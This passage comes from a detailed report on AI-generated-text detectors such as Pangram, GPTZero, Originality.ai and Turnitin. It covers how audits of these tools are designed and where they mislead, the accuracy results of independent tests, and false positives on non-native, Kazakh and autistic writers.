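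An audit's result depends largely on the choice of prompts. With basic prompts alone, the test would have made all three detectors look almost perfect. An auditor can also choose samples that make a detector look less accurate than it usually is. For Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*, a journalist noticed that Pangram tended to miss AI text that rhymed or repeated itself, and put together 588 samples to exploit this. Pangram labelled 86% of them human. This is a real weakness, but the figure doesn't measure how often Pangram misses ordinary AI text, because the journalist chose the samples to make it fail.

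An audit's results also depend on which generators it includes. When it released version 3.3 in May 2026, Pangram (2026) acknowledged in *Meet Pangram 3.3!* that its detector had been missing text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models, and said the update focused on those. A month later, Epoch AI found that Pangram missed 5% of the imitations by Claude, 5% of those by GPT-5.5 and 20% of those by Google's Gemini. The update may be part of the reason, but Gemini's imitations might also just be harder to detect, since GPTZero missed them most often too (14%, against 8% and 10% for the others). Either way, an audit with only Claude and GPT-5.5 would have found a miss rate for Pangram that was half as high.

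A model may also reproduce a human passage that it saw in training or in the prompt, in which case the audit will count human wording as AI text. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, faced this problem when building a detector for mathematical papers. They removed passages from papers that predated ChatGPT, gave a model the rest of each paper and had it fill the gap. This method produces closely matched pairs of human and AI passages but makes copying more likely. They discarded the 0.3% of AI passages that shared more than a tenth of their eight-word sequences with the original.

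### Removing give-aways

The two sets of passages should differ as little as possible except in who wrote them. Epoch AI removed titles and headings because a detector might react to the format instead of the prose. GPT-5.5 had written about one and a half times the requested length, so Epoch AI cut its longer passages at the end of a sentence. This left only GPT-5.5 passages breaking off in the middle of a thought, which a detector could also pick up, so Epoch AI removed the last sentences of other passages too.

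Converting the texts can also distort an audit's results. Huang and colleagues ran text-recognition software on images of pages and found that it sometimes inserted symbols common in AI writing into human text. This raises the scores of human texts, so the detector catches less AI text at the same false positive rate.

Age is a harder difference to remove. In most audits the human texts are old and the AI texts are new, so a date in a text can reveal which kind it is. Desai and colleagues asked their chatbots to explain each verdict, and Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned a date before 2022 in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts. To test whether dates affected the verdicts, they changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. For each of three leading models, at most four of the 190 verdicts on any question changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice. One weaker model, DeepSeek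 V4.1 Flash, was more sensitive to the change.

### Recording versions and settings

Epoch AI tested Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero's model 2026-05-11-base and Originality.ai's Turbo 3.0.2. The versions matter because makers change their detectors often. Pangram released version 3.3 on 13 May 2026, changed how it divides documents of more than 450 words on 15 May, and released a bugfix on 18 May that altered up to 3% of predictions. A test spread over that week would have covered three slightly different products. On Epoch AI's 297 imitations, 3% would be nine verdicts, which is a lot compared with the 30 imitations Pangram missed. Copyscape also updates its AI detector often, and its *Release Notes* list four versions between July and October 2025.

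Larger updates can make an audit out of date. Huang and colleagues ran both Pangram 3.3.2 and Pangram 4 on mathematical proofs that leading AI models had written in LaTeX, the typesetting code mathematicians use for their papers. The older version caught 13% of the proofs and the newer one caught 36%. According to The Decoder, Pangram planned to withdraw the Pangram 3 series on 30 September 2026. After that, nobody outside the company could repeat Epoch AI's test on the same version.

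The threshold is another setting to record. Epoch AI used each detector's verdict at its default setting, which is what most users see. But the default can be badly placed. The 36% of proofs that Pangram 4 caught was the result with its own labels. When Huang and colleagues reset the threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of human passages, the same scores caught 87.5%. The detector had picked up far more than its labels revealed. (The second figure may be somewhat generous. They set the threshold on the same 3,000 human passages that they used for the test, so it depended on the three or so with the highest scores.)

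Two detectors can be hard to compare when their default thresholds differ. Pangram and Originality.ai were still comparable in Epoch AI's test because Originality.ai flagged more human passages than Pangram and also missed more AI imitations. A stricter threshold would have reduced Originality.ai's false positives, but it would have missed at least as many imitations as it did.

### Deciding what "mixed" means

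Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return a "mixed" verdict. None of Epoch AI's passages were mixed, so Epoch AI counted every "mixed" verdict as an error. An AI passage labelled "mixed" counted as missed. A human passage labelled "mixed" would have counted as a false positive, but neither detector gave any human passage that label.

If "mixed" had counted as a detection, Pangram's miss rate on the imitations would have fallen from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. Originality.ai has no such label, so its rate would have stayed the same. In 12 of its 30 misses, Pangram detected some AI writing but not enough to label the whole passage AI.

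Other researchers count "mixed" verdicts differently. Huang and colleagues treat them as AI. Desai and colleagues use the share of the text that the detector attributes to AI. They count AI-assisted text at half weight and classify the whole text as AI if the share is at least 0.5.

| | AI text, share of 0.6 | AI text, share of 0.3 | Human text, share of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | missed | missed | false positive |
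| Huang and colleagues | caught | caught | false positive |
| Desai and colleagues | caught | missed | correct |

All three rules are defensible. The best one depends on what happens after a "mixed" verdict. If a teacher would open an inquiry, the verdict should count as a flag. But an auditor should choose the rule before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to justify whichever rule gives the more favorable result.

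### Breaking down the errors

Epoch AI gave fiction, blogs and scientific writing equal shares, so Pangram's 10% miss rate on imitations is the average of 1% for fiction, 4% for blogs and 25% for scientific writing. A scientific journal would therefore miss far more imitations than a fiction magazine using the same tool. Scientific writing by Gemini accounted for 16 of the 30 misses. Without it, the overall rate would have been about 5%.

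Breaking results down leaves few texts in each group. Pangram missed 48% of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini, but sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 33% to 65%. GPTZero missed 36% of the same passages, a difference of only four texts, which is too few to conclude that it is better at recognising Gemini's scientific prose. The finding that scientific writing is the hardest genre is much more secure, because it holds for all three detectors with 99 passages each.

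The false positives call for similar caution. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were in fiction, where its false positive rate was 10%. With five passages per author, those 16 could come from as few as four writers. If so, the detector may wrongly flag a few particular styles rather than fiction in general.

Summaries of the results leave out much of this. The one-line summary on Epoch AI's page for Jaeho Lee, who wrote up the test, gives the miss rate on imitations as "roughly one in five", but only Originality.ai's 18% is close to that. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* gives an average of 13%, which agrees with the counts. It also raises concerns about the use of detectors in education. These are reasonable, but Epoch AI's scientific passages imitate established researchers, not students.

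### Who pays for the test?

Checking a detector can be expensive. Pangram 4 costs $0.05 per 100 words, so running it on the 1,089 passages in Epoch AI's test would cost about $270. Confirming Pangram's claim of one false positive in 24,000 would take 72,000 human texts, which would cost about $18,000 at 500 words each. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on only part of their sample because of the price. Huang and colleagues had more than 20,000 test pairs and scored 3,000 of them.

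Researchers therefore often accept help from the maker. Huang and colleagues received $5,000 in credits from Pangram, and *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), a study of how detectors can keep up with new generators, also used credits from the company. Bradley Emi, one of Pangram's founders, is a co-author of the study by Desai and colleagues. All three studies disclose these ties. The ties do not make their results wrong, and Huang and colleagues still reported that Pangram 4 missed nearly two-thirds of the AI-written proofs. But a maker that gives out credits can decide who gets to run large tests, and researchers who hope for more credits have a reason to soften their criticism.

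Researchers who test their own detector have a conflict of interest, as do those funded by a detector's maker. Huang and colleagues compared Pangram with a detector of their own, so their results for their own detector are closer to a maker's benchmark than to an audit.

### What can each kind of test establish?

A detector's maker can run millions of texts at little cost and knows which ones it kept out of training, advantages that outsiders can't easily match. That makes its benchmark the best source for estimates of very low false positive rates, if one trusts the maker. The benchmark is a poor source for comparisons with competitors, and the maker can leave out whatever the detector is bad at. The technical report on Pangram 4 gives a detection rate of over 99%, but excludes mathematical prompts, as Huang and colleagues point out. A benchmark is easier to trust if outsiders can afford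 to repeat it. Emi and Spero kept Pangram's 2024 benchmark to 1,976 documents, roughly what one could scan with a monthly subscription to GPTZero or Originality.ai.

In a shared task, organisers invite research teams to submit detectors, then run them all on the same hidden test set. Teams can't tune their detectors to texts they haven't seen, so this is probably the fairest way to compare methods. Most entries are research prototypes, though, so the ranking may not include the product a university is thinking of buying.

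An audit by academics or a research organisation like Epoch AI tests the products themselves and can look for particular weaknesses. With a few hundred or a few thousand texts, it can easily detect a miss rate of 10% or a false positive rate of 4%, but that sample is too small to tell a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.004%.

Journalists and trade groups usually run much smaller spot checks. For Popular Science's *Do AI writing detectors actually work?*, a journalist gave each of five tools two samples of his own writing and two by chatbots. Pangram, Grammarly and GPTZero each classified all four correctly, which would happen one time in sixteen by random guessing. The tools didn't all get AI samples from the same chatbots, and the journalist counted Grammarly's scores of 66% and 68% AI as correct. Scribbr got two out of four by labeling every sample human.

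The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, on ten articles from 2020 to 2022. The test included no AI texts, so it could only reveal false positives. Pangram gave all ten articles a score of 0% AI, but ten texts are far too few to approve a detector, since Pangram's true false positive rate on such articles could still be as high as 26%. Sidekicker, another detector, rated every article at least 71% AI, and ten mistakes out of ten are enough to rule it out for this kind of writing.

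## How accurate are text detectors in independent tests?

Independent tests have produced very different results. In a 2023 comparison of 14 tools, none reached 80% accuracy. In 2025, one detector made almost no errors on nearly 10,000 passages, and in tests published in 2026, scores ranged from 61% to 100%. Much of the variation comes from which tools the testers chose, how hard their AI texts were to recognise and how they counted errors.

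### Fourteen tools in 2023

Weber-Wulff and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, ran 54 documents through 14 tools, including Turnitin and GPTZero. They used nine documents of each of six kinds: human writing in English, human writing machine-translated into English, two kinds of unaltered ChatGPT text, ChatGPT text edited by a person, and ChatGPT text reworded by a paraphrasing tool. Only five tools were more than 70% accurate, and Turnitin did best.

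The mix of documents partly explains the low scores. On average, the tools were right about 96% of the human-written English documents, 74% of the unaltered ChatGPT documents and 42% of the ChatGPT documents that a person had edited. A third of the test was disguised AI text. A tool that made no mistakes on the other four kinds of document but caught only 40% of the disguised ones would have scored 80%.

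### Four detectors in 2025

Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflicts of interest, ran a much larger test on Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector, which was trained on GPT-2 text. Their 1,992 human passages all predate 2020. They are 1,000 novel excerpts (averaging 967 words), 300 news articles (460 words), 200 blog posts (199), 200 Amazon reviews (80), 192 résumés (790) and 100 restaurant reviews (133). GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every human passage, for a total of 7,968 AI passages.

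The ranges in this table run from the best to the worst result across genres, models or both.

| | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, best threshold for each genre | 0–0.8% | 0–2.2% | 0–2.4% | 31–78% |
| AI passages missed, best threshold for each genre | 0–2.0% | 0–4.5% | 0–7.0% | 0.5–51% |
| Human passages flagged, threshold of 0.5 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 95% |
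| AI passages missed, threshold of 0.5 | 1.3–2.7% | 2.7–37% | 0.3–2.9% | 0.5–1.8% |
| AI passages missed, FPR capped at 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% | over 99% |
| AI passages missed after rewriting by StealthGPT | 0–5% | 2–21% | 26–77% | 15–95% |

The first two rows show each detector at its best, because Jabarian and Imas picked the thresholds that worked best on these same passages. A user without labelled examples can't do that. At a threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, but with tuned thresholds it missed less than 5% in every genre.

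Only Pangram performed well when the FPR was capped at 0.5%, but GPTZero's result there looks worse than it is. GPTZero flagged the same 0.7% of human passages, about 14 texts, whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9, so those texts must have scored above 0.9. Any threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also missed all the AI passages. With a 1% cap, GPTZero missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of AI passages, about the same as its normal performance. A university's choice between these two caps would therefore determine whether GPTZero looked decent or useless.

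Texts under 50 words were harder to classify. Originality.ai did not score some of them, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of this comparison. The FPR on short texts was at most 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero in any genre. The worst case was short news passages by Claude Opus 4, of which Pangram missed 22% and GPTZero 44%. These percentages imply that there were only nine such passages, so Pangram missed two and GPTZero four. Adding up the counts for all genres and models gives a miss rate on short texts of about 2% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

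The detectors differed most on text run through StealthGPT, a humanizer. GPTZero missed more than half of it in most genres, while Pangram caught at least 95% in every genre. StealthGPT can damage the text it disguises. In one example from Jabarian and Imas, it turned a general remark about respectful language into a 2017 recommendation by a "Council of Mayo Clinic", which the original doesn't mention.

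Apart from the humanizer, this was a fairly easy test. Half of the human passages come from novels published before 2000, which few people would mistake for chatbot prose. The prompt in the appendix gives the model a topic and a length and asks it to be "clear and human-like", but includes no writing sample to imitate. When Epoch AI did supply samples, the same three commercial detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations. One of the printed "AI passages" is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write a joke about people with dwarfism, which counts as a correct detection if flagged, even though no student would submit it.

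### Tests published in 2026

*Synthetic Sources*, an audit of the web pages that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts before choosing a detector. GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the AI texts by continuing from the first four words of human texts. Neither detector made a mistake on either set, so the true miss rate on AI text of this kind is probably below 1.5%. The human texts were abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles from RAID, a public benchmark that the makers of both detectors could have used for training or tuning.

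The same researchers then tested the detectors on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. The detectors seemed to do much worse on these. Pangram classified 33 of the articles as human-written, and GPTZero 32. If all 105 were AI-written, as the researchers assumed, both tools missed about 30%.

The assumption that all the articles are AI-written is doubtful, because a website that publishes AI articles may also publish some by people. The two detectors agreed that 23 of the articles were human. If all the articles were AI-written and the detectors made their mistakes independently, they should agree on only about ten. Either the detectors tend to make the same mistakes, which is plausible given the evidence on shared misses, or some of the 23 really are human. If all 23 are human, and every article that either detector flagged is AI-written,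 Pangram's miss rate falls to 12% and GPTZero's to 11%. Even these lower rates are far worse than the perfect score on the 200 texts that the researchers generated themselves.

Some detectors did much worse on academic papers. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* reports on a June 2026 study in the International Journal for Educational Integrity that tested Pangram, Turnitin, Copyleaks and GPTZero on 160 papers. Forty were graduate theses from before ChatGPT. Forty were written entirely by ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which searches the web and writes long reports. Forty were hybrids that combined human sections with sections by GPT-4o. The last forty were the same hybrids after the researchers used a prompt to make the AI sections sound more like a student. NPR describes this last group as AI text that a person rewrote. The table shows the average percentage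 of AI text that each tool reported.

| | True share | Pangram | Turnitin | Copyleaks | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Fully AI | 100% | 85.7% | 0% | 14.0% | 14.3% |
| Hybrid | 46.3% | 45.5% | 33.9% | 23.2% | 21.9% |
| Hybrid, "humanised" | 44.8% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 23.4% | 21.2% |

Turnitin, Copyleaks and GPTZero all reported more AI text in the half-human papers than in the fully AI papers. Turnitin gave 21 of the 40 fully AI papers a 0%. The other 19 got an asterisk, which Turnitin shows instead of a number for nonzero scores below 20%, so a teacher would have had no usable warning about any of the 40. The researchers left papers with an asterisk out of Turnitin's averages, which makes it look more accurate on half-human papers than it was. Including the seven half-human papers they left out would put its average for that group between 28% and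 31%.

The researchers suggest that Deep Research was harder to detect because it was the most advanced system available to them, while the hybrids used ordinary GPT-4o. Deep Research also writes from web pages that it has just read, so its reports may contain more borrowed human wording than other chatbot text. In either case, the result shows how badly a detector can do on one product even when it does reasonably well on another from the same company. (The comparison may be a little unfair to GPTZero, whose AI percentage can express the probability of a label instead of the share of AI text.)

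Pangram was clearly the best of the four tools. NPR reports that it was correct on 37 of the 40 hybrids, but the researchers counted any score between 32.1% and 63.1% as correct. Those were the lowest and highest true shares of AI text among all the hybrids, so a paper that was one-third AI could get a score of 60% and count as correct. None of the tools gave a human paper a score above 5%, although with only 40 such papers the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 7%.

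Two other studies found trouble with partly AI-written text. Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays through Turnitin, which flagged none of the entirely human ones but tended to overstate light use of AI and understate heavy use, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026) reports on a test of 192 texts, including student essays, professional writing, AI text and hybrids, in which Originality.ai was 69% accurate and Turnitin was 61% accurate, the bottom of the range.

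These low figures are hard to compare with the others because they depend on how many hybrids the test contained. If a quarter of the texts in a test are hybrids and a detector gets them all wrong, its accuracy can't exceed 75%. The careers website Academic Jobs reports that Originality.ai recognised almost none of the hybrids. It also reports that accuracy differed by subject, at 58% for scientific writing and 96% for the humanities.

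### How far apart are the tools?

The Authors Guild's test of five detectors on ten human-written articles provides some of the clearest evidence of differences between tools. Based on the scores printed in The Decoder, the articles' average AI score was 0% with Pangram, 0.2% with Originality.ai, 1.6% with Grammarly, 39% with ZeroGPT and 87% with Sidekicker. ZeroGPT's scores also varied widely, from 5% for a piece on antitrust litigation to 76% for one about a Pulitzer Prize.

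The worst products may not be detectors at all. In *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam*, AFP fact-checkers tested three websites, JustDone AI, TextGuard and Refinely, on human writing in Dutch, Greek, Hungarian and English. All three reported high levels of AI in every sample, including passages from a 1916 Hungarian classic, and gave similar results for nonsense. JustDone found "88% AI content" in a human-written report on the US-Iran war, then offered to remove the traces of AI for up to $9.99.

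JustDone told AFP that its free version uses a lighter model and may be less precise. This explanation is hard to reconcile with AFP's finding that JustDone and Refinely seemed to work without an internet connection, as if the results were scripted. Debora Weber-Wulff, who led the 2023 comparison, called such websites "scams to sell a 'humanising' tool". They can also harm people who never use them, as in Hungary, where pro-government influencers circulated JustDone screenshots to support an unfounded claim that AI had written an opposition campaign document.

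### Why averages over "AI detectors" mislead

Averaging results across detectors is not useful when they differ this much. At a threshold of 0.5, the four detectors in Jabarian and Imas's test flagged 0%, 0.1%, 0.7% and 95% of the human-written passages. The average, 24%, is not close to any of the four rates: it is more than thirty times GPTZero's and about a quarter of RoBERTa's. Without RoBERTa, the average would be 0.3%. Someone could therefore support the claim that detectors work, or that they don't, by choosing which tools to include.

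Averages over many studies have the same problem, and they also include old results. According to MercoPress, a review of 90 studies from 2020 to 2026, published in the journal Discover Education in October 2026, found that some systems flagged human assignments as AI and that results varied considerably between systems. Both findings agree with the individual tests. But the period begins almost three years before ChatGPT and includes detectors that their makers have since withdrawn or rebuilt, so the number of favourable studies would be a poor guide to a product on sale today. The MercoPress article also links the words "AI detector" to the website of ZeroGPT, which did very badly on the Authors Guild's articles.

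*Trusting AI to detect AI* (2026) concludes that existing detection technologies are inadequate for high-stakes educational assessment, and reports that one editing strategy let up to 88% of AI content escape detection. That figure is a worst case, and the same strategy may be much less effective against the best tool. The conclusion may still be right for universities, which have to worry about students who use the most effective trick, but the figure doesn't show that all detectors are equally weak.

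Even results for the same tool can differ widely. GPTZero flagged none of the 200 human texts in the citation audit and 0.7% of Jabarian and Imas's passages. But a 2025 study put its false positive rate at around 16%, according to Qazinform's *AI detectors wrongly flag human writing, raising concerns for universities*, which summarizes an analysis in Nature. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so the tests must have differed in the version of GPTZero, the kind of writing or the treatment of "mixed" verdicts. The University of Kentucky warns in its guidance that detectors' effectiveness can change within a semester as companies release and update both detectors and language models.

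### Have detectors improved since 2023?

The rise from below 80% to nearly 100% could reflect better tools, AI text that is easier to recognise or easier tests. Easier tests explain part of it, because a third of the 2023 documents were disguised AI text, while Jabarian and Imas kept their humanizer results separate from their main ones. A fair comparison therefore uses only unaltered AI texts. In 2023, the tools caught 74% of these on average. In 2025, with tuned thresholds, the three commercial detectors caught at least 93% in every genre and for every model. Tuning the thresholds raised the 2025 figure, and some poor free tools lowered the 2023 average, but the difference is probably too large for these to explain all of it.

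Changes in the generators probably haven't made detection easier. Qazinform reports that one study found several leading detectors did better on text from older AI models than from newer ones, and detectors' trouble with Deep Research also suggests that newer models are harder to detect. If so, the tools must have improved even more than the raw figures show.

The tools themselves have probably changed, since companies such as GPTZero moved to newly trained classifiers. Jabarian and Imas dismiss earlier independent tests as out of date because those tests focus on tools with antiquated techniques, and their own results for RoBERTa support this view. On the same passages, RoBERTa could not separate human from AI text at any sensible threshold, while the commercial detectors mostly could. RoBERTa is an extreme case, though, because it was trained on GPT-2 output and was already dated by 2023.

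The improvement is much less general on disguised text. The 2023 tools correctly classified 42% of the ChatGPT documents that a person had edited. Two years later, GPTZero caught between 23% and 74% of the text that StealthGPT had rewritten, depending on the genre and model, which is not obviously better. Pangram caught 95% to 100%. A good result in 2023 also didn't reliably predict later performance. Turnitin, the most accurate tool in Weber-Wulff and colleagues' comparison, was the one that gave no usable warning about any of the 40 Deep Research papers.

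## Whose writing is wrongly flagged, and why?

The false positive rates in these tests are averages over all the human texts, and an average can hide large differences between groups of writers. Suppose 10,000 students each write an honest essay, and 1,000 of them are still learning English. A detector flags 0.5% of the native speakers' essays and 10% of the learners' essays. That makes 45 false flags for native speakers and 100 for learners, so the overall FPR is 1.45%. A university that looked only at this figure might consider the tool acceptable, even though the learners, a tenth of the students, receive more than two-thirds of the false flags.

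To find out whether a detector wrongly flags one group more often than another, an auditor has to calculate the false positive rate (FPR) separately for each group. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between an FPR of 1% and one of 2% requires about 2,300 human-written texts per group. The groups' texts should also match in genre, because a gap between English learners' exam essays and native speakers' blog posts may be due to genre rather than command of English.

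*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) is the widest attempt at such a comparison. All three researchers work at Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly. They ran four open detectors on 208,166 pairs of human and AI documents covering 41 groups. The documents include student essays with records of each writer's race, disability and English-learner status. For the detector Desklib, they report a recall of 0.77 for English learners and 0.85 for other students. If recall means the share of human essays that the detector recognised as human, Desklib wrongly flagged 23% of the learners' essays and 15% of the other students' essays.

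But it isn't clear that recall means this. Basu and colleagues say they evaluated the detectors only on human texts, yet they report precision as low as 0.01. With only human texts, every "human" verdict is correct, so precision for the human class would always be 1. They may instead have measured how well the detectors caught AI text written in each group's style, which would not measure false accusations. The design is still useful, but the numbers need a clearer definition before anyone relies on them.

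### The TOEFL essays of 2023

The best-known evidence of a gap in false positive rates comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. In March 2023, they ran seven detectors, including GPTZero, Originality.ai and ZeroGPT, on two sets of human essays. One set was 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, from a Chinese educational forum. The other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written.

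Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, all seven would have flagged about three essays at most. So a student who tried to clear their name by running an essay through several of these tools would often have got the same wrong answer.

Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%, so the detectors flagged the original essays far more often than the versions a chatbot had edited. When ChatGPT simplified the words in the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. This is good evidence that word choice affected the verdicts, because each essay's subject and argument stayed roughly the same.

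The comparison between the two groups is weaker because the writers differed in age, country and task as well as native language, and all the TOEFL essays came from one website. Liang and colleagues call their work a pilot study and acknowledge its small samples. The gap of 56 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but the study can't show how much of it comes from being a non-native speaker.

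### Predictable words and unpredictable mistakes

Liang and colleagues attribute the false flags to learners' smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. A learner is more likely to write "very important" where a native speaker might write "pivotal" or "no small matter". The common phrase lowers the essay's perplexity, so a detector that relies on this measure is more likely to flag the essay. The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

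But learners also make mistakes, which raise perplexity because a misspelt word or a wrong ending is hard to predict. Whether learners' writing is more or less predictable overall depends on which effect is stronger, and that can vary between languages.

*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) studies Czech, which has many more word endings to get wrong than English. It compares the logarithm of perplexity, which it calls entropy, in 450 essays by non-native speakers and 450 by native-speaking schoolchildren.

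| | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|
| English (Liang and colleagues' essays) | 2.50 | 2.99 |
| Czech | 3.48 | 3.19 |
| Czech, more advanced writers | 2.97 | 2.85 |

The non-native essays were more predictable in English, as Liang and colleagues had found, but less predictable in Czech. The third row compares only 29 essays per group, so its difference could easily be due to chance. Among the learners, the advanced writers' Czech was clearly more predictable than the others', which makes sense if they made fewer mistakes. With a detector based on perplexity, a student's risk of being falsely flagged could therefore rise as their Czech improves.

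Professional editing offers another way to test this, because it changes the language of a text but not its author or subject. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 documents by non-native speakers of English, each in its original form and after a native-speaking editor had revised it. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. Most date from before ChatGPT, and on these the share that Fast-DetectGPT flagged rose from 25% before editing to 32% after it. For MAGE, a trained classifier, it fell from 17% to 8%. (Another table in the paper gives somewhat different sizes for these changes, but in the same directions.)

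The rise for Fast-DetectGPT fits the Czech result, since correcting mistakes makes a text more predictable. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, richer vocabulary made detectors less likely to flag the TOEFL essays, but correcting the English doesn't necessarily have the same effect. A student who pays for editing to avoid a false flag may become more likely to get one, depending on which detector the university uses.

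### Do newer detectors still have the gap?

GPTZero stopped using perplexity later in 2023, and the other leading products are now trained classifiers too, so Liang and colleagues' figures can't be used to estimate their current error rates. The later evidence is mixed.

Al Ali and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same English essays. It wrongly flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%) and none of the American ones. That is still a very high rate, but a clear improvement on 2023, when the best of the seven detectors flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. The true improvement could be smaller, because Liang and colleagues published their essays and any detector's maker could have trained on them since.

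Low perplexity doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. Among these English essays, Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with predictability, and the slight correlation was in the opposite direction from what that explanation predicts. The classifier may have been trained mainly on human writing by fluent writers. The essays are also the same, so the old problem of comparing Chinese test-takers with American eighth-graders remains.

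In Czech, Plagramme flagged 2 of 100 essays by non-native writers and 1 of 100 by native writers. Al Ali and colleagues also trained two detectors of their own and found no consistent disadvantage for non-native writers. The Plagramme result rules out a gap as large as the one in English, but the samples are too small to rule out a difference of a few percentage points.

An audit can easily mistake a formatting difference for bias against non-native writers. One detector that Al Ali and colleagues built flagged 48% of the non-native essays and 28% of the native ones. But the native essays contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible character that the detector associated with human writing. After the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the detector flagged 58% of the native essays, which reversed the apparent bias.

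Other recent work does find a gap. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, cites a 2026 test by Stowe and colleagues in which essays by English learners were labeled machine-written more often across sixteen systems. Turnitin, assessing its own detector, claimed in 2023 that there was a significant gap only on texts shorter than the tool's 300-word minimum.

Park and colleagues' study can't settle the question because all its writers were non-native speakers, but it does show that false positive rates vary greatly between detectors. On the original documents from before ChatGPT, the rate was 0.0% for Binoculars and 100% for one of the simplest probability measures. The highest rates arose partly because the researchers rescaled every detector's score and applied one fixed threshold. The study also included no AI texts, so it can't show how many Binoculars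 would have caught while keeping its false positive rate at zero. Still, the result for Binoculars is hard to reconcile with the idea that likelihood methods inevitably flag non-native writers.

None of the thirteen detectors in that study was a commercial product. A university choosing between Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin would need to group its own students' pre-ChatGPT essays by first language and run them through each detector.

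### When a detector fails for a whole language

Some detectors fail for nearly everyone who writes in a particular language. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) collected 3,811 Kazakh passages written before ChatGPT's release and tested detectors on 1,530 of them. Turnitin, GPTZero, Copyleaks, Originality.ai and Pangram don't list Kazakh as a supported language, so he tested five free, downloadable detectors, all trained on English. He also built his own by fine-tuning mDeBERTa, a multilingual language model, on human and AI texts in Kazakh. The AI passages in this table come from the same four generators as the AI texts in his training data.

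| Detector | AUROC | Human passages flagged | AI passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMR | 0.292 | 81.4% | 52.2% |
| Desklib | 0.537 | 59.3% | 68.6% |
| Fakespot | 0.621 | 25.5% | 35.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 0.650 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| HC3 | 0.499 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned mDeBERTa, threshold of 0.5 | 0.998 | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuned mDeBERTa, adjusted threshold | 0.998 | 0.8% | 98.8% |

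TMR does worse than chance on this material, with an AUROC of 0.292. It usually rates a human passage as more likely to be AI-written than an actual AI passage, and reversing its verdicts would make it more accurate. If 5% of the texts a school received were AI-written, 97% of the texts TMR flagged would be human-written. HC3 has a false positive rate of zero only because it flags nothing.

Ozaman, a native speaker, checked a random sample of 52 human passages and judged only 33 to be sound. Most of the others were broken or cut off, and five read like machine translation, so a few "false" flags may be correct. But TMR still did badly on the sound passages, flagging 28 of the 33.

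His own fine-tuned detector ranks the passages almost perfectly but still flags 7.6% of the human ones at the default threshold. Suppose every AI passage scores above 0.99, 92 of 100 human passages score below 0.1, and the other eight score between 0.6 and 0.95. The AUROC is 1 because every AI passage outscores every human one. But a threshold of 0.5 wrongly flags eight human passages, while a threshold of 0.97 would flag none. Training pushes the scores of the two classes apart, but it doesn't guarantee that 0.5 will separate them in new texts.

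Ozaman fixed this by setting the threshold on 391 human passages that he had kept out of training, so that the detector flagged 1% of them. On the test passages, false flags fell from 76 to 8 per 1,000 human texts. The fix is easy but not very precise, because only about four of the 391 passages determine the threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the new false positive rate runs from 0.1% to 3.7%. With the stricter threshold, the detector also caught fewer passages by KazLLM, a model built in Kazakhstan that was not in its training data. The share it caught fell from 86% to 47%.

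Even with a good threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 2.4% of the human passages without digits, compared with 0.6% of those with digits. Most of the human passages contained digits, unlike most of the AI passages. A student writing about a poem may therefore be more likely to be wrongly flagged than one writing about a war, because the topic calls for fewer numbers.

### Autistic writers

Some autistic students and academics have blamed their writing style for false accusations of AI use. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested this idea on 59,947 Reddit posts. Some posts came from 13 forums for autistic people, and the rest came from 12 general forums with similar kinds of personal stories. They used the detector OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text by GPT-2.

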